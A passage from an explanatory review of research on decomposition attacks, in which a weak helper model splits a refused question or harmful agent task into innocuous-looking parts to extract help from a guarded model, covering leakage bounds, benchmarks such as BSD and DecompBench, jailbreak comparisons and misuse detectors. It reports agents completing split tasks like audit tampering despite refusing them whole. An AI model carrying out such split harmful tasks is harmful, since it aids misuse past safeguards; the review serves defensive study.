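where $L$ is the largest expected leak that a single uncensored reply could cause for any attacker in $\Phi$. If $L$ is already below $\varepsilon$, nothing needs withholding. (The 2024 draft has "max" in place of "min", apparently a misprint, since the mechanism would then never withhold anything.) For the four cities, an honest answer leaks 1.39 nats, so an expected leak of 0.048 requires $t = 0.035$. The two designs have the same expected leak from one reply but treat users very differently.

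| | Names a city at random | Usually returns an empty reply |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the true answer | 40% | 3.5% |
| Chance of a false answer | 60% | 0% |
| User's highest possible belief in Porto after one reply | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| After 25 tries | 91% sure, with the average mix of replies | 59% chance of being certain |

The second design misleads nobody, but about one user in 29 learns the secret outright on the first attempt. A provider worried about a single disastrous disclosure might prefer false answers, and one worried about misinforming the public might prefer silence.

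If empty replies are worthless to an ordinary user, that user's expected benefit falls to exactly $t$ times what it was, a loss of 96.5 per cent in the example. If the total leak over 25 attempts must stay at 0.048 nats, each attempt can leak only a twenty-fifth of that, and the assistant would answer about once in 700 times. The 2024 draft gives a more general bound for $k$ uses of the mechanism, which also depends on how much the model's answers vary once the forbidden answer is fixed. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that this bound rises in proportion to the number of interactions, so controlling the total requires much noisier and less useful replies.

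Because $L$ comes from the most revealing question anyone could ask, the same $t$ applies to every question. A traveller asking about luggage allowances would get an empty reply as often as someone asking for the secret city. Glukhov and colleagues note that the overall loss of usefulness could be smaller if the developer can work out which questions don't need the mechanism. The developer would have to make that choice without using the secret, because giving empty replies only to questions about Porto would identify the site.

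### What an ordinary user can still learn

Randomised response is a blunt method, and a cleverer mechanism might cost less. Glukhov and colleagues therefore prove a limit that applies to every mechanism satisfying the ceiling for single replies. They assume that ordinary users also come for information, and measure the benefit as mutual information. Let $D$ be what the ordinary user wants to know, $C$ the answer to a forbidden question, and $R$ the reply. Then

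$$I(D; R) \le \varepsilon + \inf_{q,\,p}\left[\, H(D \mid C) + I_{A_q^c}(C; R) \,\right]$$

The left-hand side is how much the ordinary user learns from the reply. On the right, $H(D \mid C)$ is the uncertainty about $D$ that would remain if the user knew $C$, and $I_{A_q^c}(C; R)$ is the part of the information about $C$ that concerns permitted answers. "Inf" means the smallest value over all the forbidden questions and attackers the provider has listed.

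The proof bounds the information a reply reveals about $D$ by the sum of two terms. The first is the information the reply reveals about $C$. It has a forbidden part, which the mechanism keeps to at most $\varepsilon$, and a permitted part. The second is the information the reply would reveal about $D$ to someone who already knew $C$. This is at most $H(D \mid C)$, the uncertainty about $D$ that remains once $C$ is known.

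Under the theorem, an ordinary user can learn much only if the forbidden knowledge does not itself determine what they want to know, or if the reply mostly makes permitted answers more believable. An architect who wants to know whether the new office will have four floors or five may meet the first condition. If both are equally likely in every city, $H(D \mid C)$ is $\ln 2$ and the theorem allows a full answer. A job-seeker deciding where to rent a flat wants to know the city, which is the secret itself, so $H(D \mid C)$ is zero.

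Dual-use questions are harder to classify. Suppose a bakery has a secret cake recipe that consists of ten either-or choices, such as baking at 160 or 180 degrees, which makes 1,024 possible recipes. A home baker asks the bakery's assistant about the temperature. The recipe determines the answer, so $H(D \mid C)$ is zero, but an honest reply can still be nearly harmless. It rules out half the recipes but leaves 511 wrong ones that fit as well as the secret one. Someone with no other information now assigns the right recipe a probability of 1/512, an IIL of about 0.0014 nats. The home baker has still learned all they wanted, because nearly all the information concerns permitted recipes.

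The leak is much larger if $\Phi$ includes an attacker who already knows the other nine choices. Only two recipes remain possible for that attacker, so the same reply about the temperature raises their belief in the correct one from one half to one, a leak of 0.69 nats. To keep the expected leak to 0.0014 nats for this attacker, randomised response would have to withhold the temperature from everyone about 998 times in a thousand. The provider can therefore answer home bakers freely only if it assumes that nobody has collected the other answers.

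Glukhov and colleagues suggest in the draft that some mechanisms could be more useful than others because they make attackers more confident in permitted conclusions. An honest reply can do this when it still leaves many wrong recipes possible. When only two recipes remain, a reply can make the attacker more confident in the permitted one only by misleading them.

The theorem sets an upper limit on usefulness but doesn't guarantee any, since an assistant that always returned an empty reply would also satisfy the inequality. The limit is the smallest value over every forbidden question and every attacker, so adding a question to the provider's list, even as a precaution, can lower the limit on what ordinary users may learn but never raise it.

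### Bits leaked per query

The ceiling $\varepsilon$ limits what an attacker learns from a fixed number of replies. Kaneko and Baldwin turn the problem round and ask how many queries an attacker needs. Their main result is

$$N_{\min}(\varepsilon) \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I(Z; T)}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate the attacker will tolerate, not a limit on leakage. $T$ is the property the attacker wants to determine. $Z$ is everything the attacker can observe from one query, which may include the text of the answer, the probabilities the model gave to possible next words, and its written reasoning. $I(Z; T)$ is the mutual information between $Z$ and $T$, in bits per query.

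Under this formula, doubling the information in each reply halves the number of queries needed, while greater accuracy requires comparatively few extra queries. An error rate of 1 per cent requires about 6.6 bits in total, or 664 queries at a hundredth of a bit each. A rate of 0.1 per cent requires about 10 bits, or 997 queries.

As a lower bound, the formula is wrong for yes-or-no properties. A reply that plainly discloses one carries at most one bit and settles the matter in a single query, but the formula demands at least seven queries for an error rate of 1 per cent. The version that Kaneko and Baldwin derive for a property with $K$ equally likely values is sound:

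$$N_{\min}(\varepsilon) \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1}{I(Z; T)}$$

This version assumes that the replies are independent once $T$ is fixed. For the bakery's 1,024 recipes and an error rate of 1 per cent, the numerator is 8.9 bits, so a user needs at least nine replies of one bit each, close to the ten choices in the recipe. For the assistant that names cities at random, each reply carries about 0.078 bits, so a user needs at least 11 replies to identify the site with an error rate of 10 per cent. For a yes-or-no property, the numerator is negative, so any number of replies satisfies the bound. The simpler formula follows from this one only when $K$ is large enough compared with $1/\varepsilon$.

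Kaneko and Baldwin also describe a strategy that needs roughly $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)/I(Z;T)$ queries. The attacker keeps a running total of the evidence for each candidate answer and stops when one is far enough ahead. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide to how many queries an attack needs when every reply is a weak, noisy hint, even where it isn't a strict minimum.

The experiments support the inverse relationship between leakage and the number of queries an attack needs. Plotted on logarithmic scales, queries against leakage should form a line with a slope of −1. For attackers who adjusted each query to earlier replies, the average slopes for the seven models were between −1.03 and −0.97. For attackers who did not adjust, the slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, and the attacks took far more queries. Making the model's choice of words less random reduced leakage and increased the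 number of queries needed.

Kaneko and Baldwin report that the number of queries an attack needs drops from about a thousand to a few dozen when the attacker can see the model's probabilities and reasoning, which suggests that hiding both makes such attacks take at least ten times as many queries. Hiding them also hurts legitimate users, such as a programmer who uses the probabilities to judge how reliable an answer is, or a student who wants to check the steps.

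Kaneko and Baldwin estimate $I(Z;T)$ with methods that give lower bounds, and they describe taking the largest of three such estimates as conservative. For a defender it is the opposite, since underestimating the leak means overestimating how many queries an attack needs. The experiments also never had the attacker draw a forbidden conclusion from several permitted facts. Hiding the reasoning would do much less against an inferential adversary, who wants the content of the answers. For example, the reply to the home baker discloses the oven temperature whether or not the assistant shows how it got there.

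### From the bounds to a working service

Glukhov and colleagues prove properties of randomised response but do not run it on a language model. Their experiments instead test attacks against existing filters and safety training. To apply the theory, a provider would need several things that the theorems assume.

A mechanism that limits leakage would need a list of malicious questions, as an evaluator does to calculate IIL. A longer list protects more secrets but makes answers less useful to ordinary users, as already described. For a general-purpose model, somebody would have to keep the list up to date across several sciences.

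The set of starting beliefs, $\Phi$, is even harder to choose. If it includes a user who thinks Porto has only a one in a thousand chance, an honest answer can leak 6.9 nats instead of 1.39, and randomised response must cut $t$ from 3.5 per cent to 0.7 per cent. Users' background knowledge matters as much as the probabilities they assign. Suppose the assistant tells a contractor that the project's code name is Douro. Most people would learn nothing from this, but someone who knows that the company names its projects after local rivers would learn that the site is Porto. If the provider includes all the background knowledge that anyone might have, almost any reply could be decisive for somebody. It can leave some of that knowledge out, but then the guarantee doesn't cover the people who have it.

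Glukhov and colleagues propose narrowing the problem by making stronger assumptions about what attackers know, or by looking for information bottlenecks, which are facts that attackers need but do not have. A provider could then protect those facts and answer other questions normally. This resembles Quist's keystone principle for state secrets, under which at least one part of a divided secret stays classified. If the job adverts and staff fares were already public, the building permits would be the bottleneck, and the restrictions would affect only contractors. The approach fails if attackers can find the missing fact in a library or reach the same conclusion by another route.

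Leakage is hard to measure when answers are free text. The example with random cities has four possible replies, each with a known probability. To calculate the leak from a real chatbot, an evaluator would need the probability of every possible text under every possible state of the secret. Even deciding what a single text conveys is difficult, because a harmless-looking string may be a forbidden one in disguise, as Glukhov and colleagues argued in 2023. To avoid the calculation, the 2024 draft proposes replacing $L$ with the attacker's whole initial uncertainty about the forbidden answers. This is more cautious, so the mechanism withholds more, and the provider still needs to know what that uncertainty is.

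More recent work comes closer to measuring such leaks directly. The adversary in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* practises on a public model before choosing a victim. A company could run similar tests on its own assistant, entering Porto as the secret in some tests and Graz in others, then comparing the replies. This works when the secret is in the assistant's instructions, but it is much harder for knowledge from training, because an evaluator cannot simply change one fact of chemistry and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

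All of these guarantees depend on limiting the number of questions. With a fixed allowance per reply, $k\varepsilon$ grows without limit as replies accumulate. For the assistant that names cities at random, 29 replies at 0.048 nats each add up to more than the 1.39 nats there are to learn. A provider can limit an account to a few questions, but the $k$ in the theorem counts all the replies that one attacker collects, including those obtained by friends or through other accounts. The provider could instead fix the random choice for each question, so that everyone gets the same reply and repeating the question reveals nothing new. The assistant would then have to recognise every rewording as the same question, and ordinary users who received an empty reply would have no reason to try again.

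## Experiments: what attackers gain from permitted answers

Researchers have tested decomposition attacks on working models since 2024. They usually measure how well a helper model does on its own and how well it does with access to a guarded model. The difference is the uplift. A large uplift means little if the helper's score on its own was unfairly low, or if the guarded model would have done the whole task if asked.

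### Belief before and after

Glukhov and colleagues took their questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). They kept those that at least one of two filters, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, flagged as unsafe, which left 126 questions on biology, 283 on chemistry and 335 on computer security.

The helpers were three small models that anyone can download. The guarded models, which included Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B from 2024, were roughly six to ten times as large. For each question, the researchers recorded the probability that the helper gave to the correct option, and skipped the question if the helper already gave any option a probability above about 97 per cent. The helper could then send up to six sub-questions, in two rounds of three, so the first replies could inform the second round. Filters checked every sub-question and reply, and the helper received nothing if a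 filter flagged either one. The researchers then gave the helper all the answers it had received and recorded its probability for the correct option again.

In one biology example, the helper initially assigned a probability of 84 per cent to a wrong option and 10 per cent to the right one. After three sub-questions, it assigned 98.5 per cent to the right option, an IIL of about 2.25 nats.

For comparison, the researchers adapted PAIR, a jailbreak method in which one model writes a disguised request, reads the reply and revises the request. PAIR was also limited to six messages. On the biology example, it left the helper 80 per cent sure of the right option, a gain of 1.66 nats from the same starting point.

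The published paper presents its main results as charts, but the 2024 preprint by Glukhov and colleagues gives numbers for a smaller version of the experiment, which had no computer security questions and used Llama Guard as the only filter. The leakage columns show the average IIL and its standard error. The last column shows how many messages the filter flagged per attack, usually out of six.

| Helper | Method | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attack (biology, chemistry) |
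|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Splitting | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.34, 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | PAIR | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 1.15, 2.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Splitting | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.03, 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PAIR | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.13, 0.58 |

If the logarithm is natural, a rise in belief from 25 to 81 per cent means a leak of 0.95 nats, and a rise from 25 to 55 per cent means a leak of 0.43. Splitting leaked more than PAIR in all four comparisons, although the chemistry result for Mistral could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32). Results from the published experiment, which used more models and filters, also suggest that splitting leaks more. Splitting was also faster in that experiment, because the helper often needed fewer than six questions.

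These averages are biased in the attacker's favour, because IIL does not penalise ruling out the right answer. Suppose a helper that considers four options equally likely reads some irrelevant text and becomes certain of one at random. It will score 1.39 nats a quarter of the time and zero otherwise, so it will average 0.35 nats although it has learned nothing. That is higher than three of the four PAIR scores in the table and close to the lowest score for splitting. The biology score of 0.95 is too high to explain this way, but the chemistry scores are weaker evidence of leakage. Giving the helper answers to unrelated questions would show how much of the measured leakage is only misplaced confidence.

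The published paper also reports how often a helper corrected a wrong best guess. This measure has a similar weakness, because it leaves out right answers that became wrong. A helper that guessed again at random would correct about a quarter of its mistakes.

Glukhov and colleagues describe two common reasons for failure. Helpers often wrote sub-questions that nobody could answer, such as asking what a program would print without including the program. Some test questions also asked for a single fact and couldn't be broken into useful parts. For example, no series of easier questions to the bakery's assistant would lead to a specific oven temperature. Single-fact questions were more common in chemistry, which may partly explain why biology leaked more.

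The published experiment still has no baseline in which the helper splits the questions and answers the parts by itself.

### Combining a weak model with a strong one

Jones and colleagues tested how much splitting a task achieves without a guarded model. In most of their experiments, they ran each model alone on the whole task, then alone on the task split into parts, and then together with another model. The guarded models were the three sizes of Anthropic's Claude 3, from March 2024, and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3. The other models were weaker ones that anyone could download.

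The researchers chose four kinds of task: writing working programs that contain a deliberate security flaw (300 examples), writing hacking scripts (130), creating explicit images (300), and writing sets of tweets intended to make particular readers think worse of a politician. The table gives some of the success rates, in per cent. The column for the helper alone uses the better of its two attempts, one with the task whole and one with it split into parts.

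| Task | Helper | Helper alone | Guarded model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed program | Llama 2 70B | 3.3 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
| Flawed program | Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 0.0 | 49.7 |
| Flawed program | Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 0.0 | 31.3 |
| Hacking script | Mixtral 8x7B | 10.8 | 1.5 | 21.5 |
| Image, everyday activity | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 14.0 |
| Image, unrealistic setting | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 |
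| Image, yoga on a beach | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 54.0 |

The guarded model in the first four rows is Claude 3 Opus, the largest of the three. Splitting the task did not help Mistral 7B when it worked without a guarded model. It wrote acceptable flawed programs 24.3 per cent of the time when it did the whole task at once, and 17.0 per cent when it did the parts separately. The gains therefore came from the guarded model's work.

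The paper's best-known result, the rise in success rate from about 3 to 43 per cent, is its largest gain on flawed programs. The same guarded model added 25 percentage points to Mistral 7B's success rate and only 6 to Mixtral's. With the smallest Claude 3 model, Mixtral did slightly worse than it had alone. Jones and colleagues conclude that success rises as either model improves, and they expect the risk to grow. Most of their comparisons fit that conclusion, but Llama 2 13B did worse than the smaller Llama 2 7B with every version of Claude 3, and Mixtral did worse than the smaller Mistral 7B.

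For the tweets, adding the guarded model raised success by 5 percentage points with one reader to persuade and by 33 with two. GPT-4 simulated the readers from old tweets by accounts linked to a Russian disinformation operation. This protected real people from manipulation, but it means the experiment measured GPT-4's predictions about fictional readers.

GPT-4 also judged the programs and scripts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, along with having used Claude 3 Opus to write the tasks. Some of the researchers struggled to check the code without a model's help. They argue that expert review of 12,000 outputs would have cost too much, that they did not adjust the attack to get better judgements from GPT-4, and that the largest gains are too big for judging errors to explain. The last argument is convincing for a rise from 3 to 43 per cent, but much less so for Mixtral's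 rise from 25 to 31. The researchers labelled the images themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which method had produced each one.

The researchers tried only mild jailbreaks and accept that stronger ones might beat combinations of models on some tasks, but they argue that fixing every jailbreak would not stop such combinations. They also regard their success rates as a lower limit, since they used simple methods and did not train a helper for the purpose.

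### Hard enough to need help

Both studies are open to the objection that the attacker may not have needed the guarded model, or may not have needed to split the task. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that a fair test question must be too hard for weak models, because otherwise the attacker could use one instead of the guarded model. The guarded model must also refuse the question, because otherwise the attacker could ask it directly. And a strong model without safeguards must be able to answer it, because otherwise a failed attack would not be evidence that the safeguards worked.

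Existing tests met these conditions poorly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9 per cent of WMDP questions without refusing. On the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench, a common jailbreak test, most of the weak models that Brown and colleagues tried scored above 80 per cent with a simple jailbreak. They also report that later models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, do not refuse the example tasks in Jones and colleagues' paper. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet had refused at least 96 per cent of the hacking tasks, so attackers may not need to split up a task that one model refuses if they use its successor.

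Brown and colleagues built a new question set, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD), which they also used to test detection methods. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them more dangerous and difficult. They kept a question only if GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 all chose the same answer, which they took as a sign that strong models could answer it. Then they removed the questions that Claude Sonnet was willing to answer. Last, they kept only those that two weaker models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, got wrong in at least four of five runs.

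The main text starts from 4,800 candidate questions. Of these, 4,042 passed the agreement test, 1,227 of those also drew refusals, and 50 biology questions remained. An appendix instead describes three rounds with 7,500 candidates in total. These produced 57 questions, and the researchers dropped seven that were too similar to others. On either count, about 1 per cent or fewer of the candidates survived. The researchers also made 15 questions on computer security, where splitting helped less, partly because models refused fewer of those questions in the first place.

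To check difficulty, the researchers tested ten models that rarely refuse. Scores on BSD closely followed the models' general performance on other biology tests, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. The correlation for WMDP's biology questions was only 0.11.

### When splitting beats a jailbreak

The next table gives the percentage of the 50 biology questions that each attack got right. The helper was Qwen2.5-7B, and each attack could send 12 requests per question to the guarded model. The researchers tested four jailbreak methods, and the table shows the most successful one for each model. For the last column, they gave the helper extra training in splitting questions.

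| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak tested | Splitting | Splitting after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| o3 (2025) | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 42.0 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
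| o3-mini (2025) | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |

Splitting had its clearest advantage against GPT-5, which refused nearly every question and resisted the jailbreaks well. The o3-mini model seldom refused, so an attacker could ask it directly, and splitting added only about four percentage points.

The table only partly supports Brown and colleagues' claim that decomposition attacks are often stronger than the best jailbreaks. Without the extra training, decomposition beat the best jailbreak only on GPT-5. With the training, it also did so on o3 and GPT-4o. The results suggest that decomposition becomes the better method once a developer has made a model hard to jailbreak, but GPT-5 is the only model in the table that was clearly hard to jailbreak.

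The guarded models treated some of the sub-questions as harmful. GPT-5 answered 48.3 per cent of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.0 per cent, so an attacker relying on this helper had to work from incomplete answers. The share of sub-questions that a model answered was a good predictor of how often the attack succeeded.

Splitting a question also loses information. When Brown and colleagues split WMDP questions that the strong model would have answered anyway, accuracy fell. A small helper chooses the parts and combines the answers less well than the strong model would. The drop in accuracy makes it unlikely that the gains on BSD came only from spending more steps on each question.

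Brown and colleagues also use the finding to criticize the WMDP experiment by Glukhov and colleagues. They argue that if strong models answer these questions directly, splitting the questions is a poor model of misuse. But Glukhov and colleagues put filters around their guarded models and chose only questions that a filter flagged, so direct questions would have got no reply. Their results therefore apply to a service with such filters, and an attacker could have used a service without them.

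### How much the guarded model added

The rise from 1.3 to 45.3 per cent on GPT-5 overstates the uplift, because Brown and colleagues count a refusal as a wrong answer. This puts the 1.3 per cent far below what a person could get by guessing. Someone who asks the company's assistant which of four cities the company has chosen, and gets a refusal, can still pick one and be right a quarter of the time.

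Brown and colleagues define uplift as the gain over the weak model's score when it answered the questions directly, which was near chance. They also ran a stricter comparison, in which Qwen2.5-7B split the questions, answered the parts and combined the answers without a guarded model. With three to nine parts, it got 27.6 to 33.2 per cent right. GPT-5 added about 12 to 18 percentage points to those scores, and about 18 to 21 after the extra training in splitting.

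This stricter comparison also deals with a problem in how the researchers chose the questions. They used Qwen2.5-7B to help screen the questions, keeping ones it got wrong, and then used the same model as the attacker's helper. Some of those wrong answers would have been bad luck, so the model would be expected to do a little better on a second attempt even without help.

Fifty questions is a small sample. The paper gives a margin of 2.5 percentage points for the 45.3 per cent on GPT-5, but if the 50 are treated as a sample of all the questions that could have met the three conditions, the standard error is about 7 points. The 27-point gap between splitting and the best jailbreak on GPT-5 is too large for this error to explain. The four-point gap on o3-mini isn't, and neither are most of the small differences between methods on other models.

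Brown and colleagues treat agreement among three strong models as a proxy for correctness, citing earlier research that did the same, and no biologist certified the answers. But models trained on similar texts can share a mistake, and one of the three had written the questions. If all three are wrong about a question, an attack counts as successful when the helper gives the same wrong answer, which would be no use to anyone who tried to act on it. The strong correlation with other biology tests makes widespread errors unlikely, but it can't show that any particular answer is right.

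As in the WMDP experiment, the multiple-choice options also help the attacker. The helper had all of them when it chose its sub-questions, so it could ask about each one in turn.

Choosing good sub-questions takes some skill. The extra training raised success on o3 from 52.0 to 68.8 per cent and on Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 52.8 to 65.6 per cent. It made almost no difference when the helper worked without a guarded model, so it seems to have improved the questions without making the helper more knowledgeable. Glukhov and colleagues likewise blamed many of their failures on poor sub-questions, and they expect freely available models to ask better ones in future. The experiments may therefore understate what a more skilled attacker could do.

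### Stronger helpers gain less

Qwen2.5-7B is a small model, and an attacker in 2025 could have downloaded much better ones. Brown and colleagues repeated the test with four of them, using six sub-questions and no extra training. Qwen2.5-72B got 68 per cent of the biology questions right by itself and 78 per cent with GPT-5. The larger Qwen3-235B got 73 per cent both by itself and with GPT-5, but 85 per cent with Gemini 2.5 as the guarded model.

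Llama 3.1 405B appeared to benefit more, rising from 34 to 71 per cent with GPT-5. But it started low partly because it refused some questions. Some of the gain therefore came from avoiding those refusals, which an attacker could instead remove with further training, rather than from knowledge that only GPT-5 could supply.

These results weaken the claim that the questions are too hard for openly available models. The questions were too hard for the two weak models in the filter, but a larger model could answer most of them. The results also raise a doubt about the answer key. If Qwen3-235B is the version of Qwen3 that helped certify the answers, its answers here differed from its earlier ones on about a quarter of the questions.

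Brown and colleagues give several reasons the measurements would matter even if open models caught up. A weak model can be a cheap, imperfect substitute for a person with little expertise, though trials with people are needed to show how good a substitute it is. A provider's service may be much faster than anything the attacker can run. In their example, the attacker's computer produces one token, or piece of a word, per second, and the provider's produces 100. The provider may also have connected its model to private data or useful tools, and a model that is weaker overall can still be better at one part of a task. A test of 50 multiple-choice questions does not measure these plausible sources of uplift.

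### Splitting actions in 2026

More recent work has moved from questions to agents, models that can use software tools to carry out a job. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) presents DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful office tasks. An agent works in a simulated company with a database, shared files, a chat service and a code repository. The tasks cover eight kinds of harm, and financial crime and tampering with audit records make up nearly half of the set.

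The researchers designed each task as a chain of steps, none of which completes the harm alone. A separate model, GPT-4o, then turned the task into three to nine instructions. The agent carried these out one at a time, and the researchers cleared its conversation after each one. Only the changes it had made to files and records carried over to later steps. The steps therefore combined inside the simulated company. An inferential adversary usually aims to gain knowledge, but here the person giving the instructions may learn nothing new and still get the result they want.

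The tests covered seven agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both released in 2026. When given whole tasks, six of the seven refused between 88.3 and 96.4 per cent and completed at most 2.8 per cent. When the tasks came in parts, the same six refused at some point in only 5.5 to 16.6 per cent and completed 42.7 to 68.3 per cent. The newer and larger models were not the most successful. GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer split tasks than GPT-5-mini, and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. After reading the records of the runs, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed this to overthinking. Refusals explained at most about a third of any agent's failures on split tasks.

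To check that the individual instructions looked harmless, the researchers gave them one by one to three filter models, which passed about 97 per cent. A task had six instructions on average, so if the flags fell independently, about 17 per cent of tasks would contain at least one flagged instruction. A provider that blocked every flagged instruction might therefore interrupt roughly one task in six without keeping any history of requests.

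DecompBench avoids some of the weaknesses of multiple-choice tests. An agent cannot complete its tasks, such as tampering with a simulated payroll, by guessing from a list of answers. About three-quarters of the checks apply fixed rules to the files and databases. GPT-4o judged the rest, wholly or in part, and agreed with one of the researchers in 91 per cent of a sample of 150. The larger models had only one run each, but averages over 253 tasks are much steadier than averages over 50 questions.

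Refusals do not explain the whole effect of splitting. Qwen3-Coder-30B, the seventh agent, refused only 23.8 per cent of the whole tasks, yet its completion rate doubled from 15.7 to 32.0 per cent when the tasks came in parts. Shorter instructions are easier to follow, and GPT-4o had already done the planning. Brown and colleagues found the opposite for WMDP questions, where splitting lowered accuracy if the model was willing to answer. Exam questions often lack the natural stages of a long office job.

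To test whether an attacker needs a strong agent, Kothamasu and colleagues gave the whole tasks to a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed. It refused none of them but couldn't complete any. They conclude that the tasks are beyond a weak model without safeguards. However, they didn't give this model the tasks split into short instructions, as they did with the stronger agents. Qwen3-Coder-30B, which anyone can download, completed nearly a third of the split tasks. Until the weak model is tested on the split tasks too, the benchmark can show how often splitting a task gets past an agent's refusals, but not how much a guarded agent adds to what the attacker could already do.

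## Experiments: detecting split-up requests from one user

A provider that can tell which requests come from the same person can examine more than one piece of a split task. Its monitor could read anything from a single message to everything the person has ever asked, across separate conversations. Reading more takes more computing time and means the monitor also reads more innocent material.

The user worked out from three lists of cities that the new office would be in Porto. Whether a check covers all three lists depends on how much text it processes.

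| What the check reads | When it has all three lists |
|---|---|
| One request | Never |
| One request and its reply | Never |
| The conversation so far | If the user asks for all three in one conversation |
| The user's whole history | If the service can link the user's requests |
| Similar requests from many accounts | If the service groups the three requests together |

Even with all three lists, the check would still have to distinguish this user from a job-seeker who is curious about permits and flights.

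### How to score a detector

A detector usually gives each request, conversation or user a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. Recall is the share of attacks it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Lowering the threshold raises recall but also the false-positive rate.

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number, the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent case. Suppose two attacks score 9 and 5, and two innocent cases score 6 and 3. The attack scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation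 gives 1.

The AUC doesn't account for how rare attackers are. If 100 of a service's 1,000,000 users are malicious, a detector with 80 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-positive rate will flag 80 malicious users and about 10,000 innocent ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. In a test with equal numbers of malicious and innocent users, the same detector would have a precision of about 99 per cent. For this reason, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) leaves out precision and reports recall at a limited false-positive rate.

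Even the detector in this example would be unusually good. If the scores of malicious and innocent users follow bell curves of equal width, recall at a 1 per cent false-positive rate is about 2 per cent for an AUC of 0.60, 9 per cent for 0.76, 21 per cent for 0.86 and 50 per cent for 0.95. Recall of 80 per cent requires an AUC of nearly 0.99. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so these conversions are only a rough guide.

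The provider could apply a second, more expensive check to the 10,000 or so flagged users. If this check had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent of the first's, 64 malicious and about 100 innocent users would remain flagged. But checks on the same text tend to make the same mistakes, so the real result would probably be worse.

### One request at a time

Brown and colleagues tested detection with their BSD questions, which strong models usually refuse, and the easier WMDP questions, which strong models answer. They split questions from both sets into parts and measured how well the filter Llama-Guard-3-8B could tell which set a part came from. They also tested the filter on jailbreak prompts. The table gives the AUC.

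| Llama-Guard-3-8B | Parts of split questions | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| After training on the attack | 0.76 | 0.89 |

For the second row, the researchers trained the filter on a fifth of the prompts. The same helper model had written all the prompts, and few providers would have such a close sample of an attacker's requests. Even with this advantage, the filter detected split questions only slightly better than the untrained version detected jailbreaks.

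The researchers found a similar pattern in another model, Llama-3-8B, by looking at its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Jailbreak prompts produced activations close to those for the refused questions. Most parts of split questions produced activations closer to those for the WMDP questions that models answer.

The comparison was harder than everyday filtering in one way, because the innocent prompts were also parts of technical questions, while most chatbot requests look nothing like either set. But it was also easier, because it did not include matched benign requests, in which an ordinary user asks for the same help that an attacker needs.

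If a contractor and the user who wants the secret city ask the company's assistant for the list of building permits in the same words, a stateless filter must give both requests the same score. For such pairs the AUC is 0.5, counting ties as half, and training can't change that. The AUC of 0.76 therefore depended on differences in content or wording between the BSD parts and the innocent ones, and it doesn't carry over to parts without such differences.

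### The question with its answer

A filter has more context when it reads the request and the reply together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's move to this approach. Anthropic's earlier system had one filter for requests and another for replies. People hired to attack the system found that some replies looked harmless unless read with the request. The researchers replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which checks the reply as the model writes it, together with the conversation that led to it.

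The attackers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions and the answers had at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The attackers found 13 of these vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the earlier system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. The new system had about half as many vulnerabilities per query and used about 50 per cent more computing.

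With so few vulnerabilities, the difference could be due to chance. If the two systems were equally robust, the new one would have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. Attackers also needed longer to break the new system, though this comparison too is based on few cases. The only attack on it that worked on all eight questions took 100 hours to find, while four such attacks on the earlier system took an average of 27 hours each.

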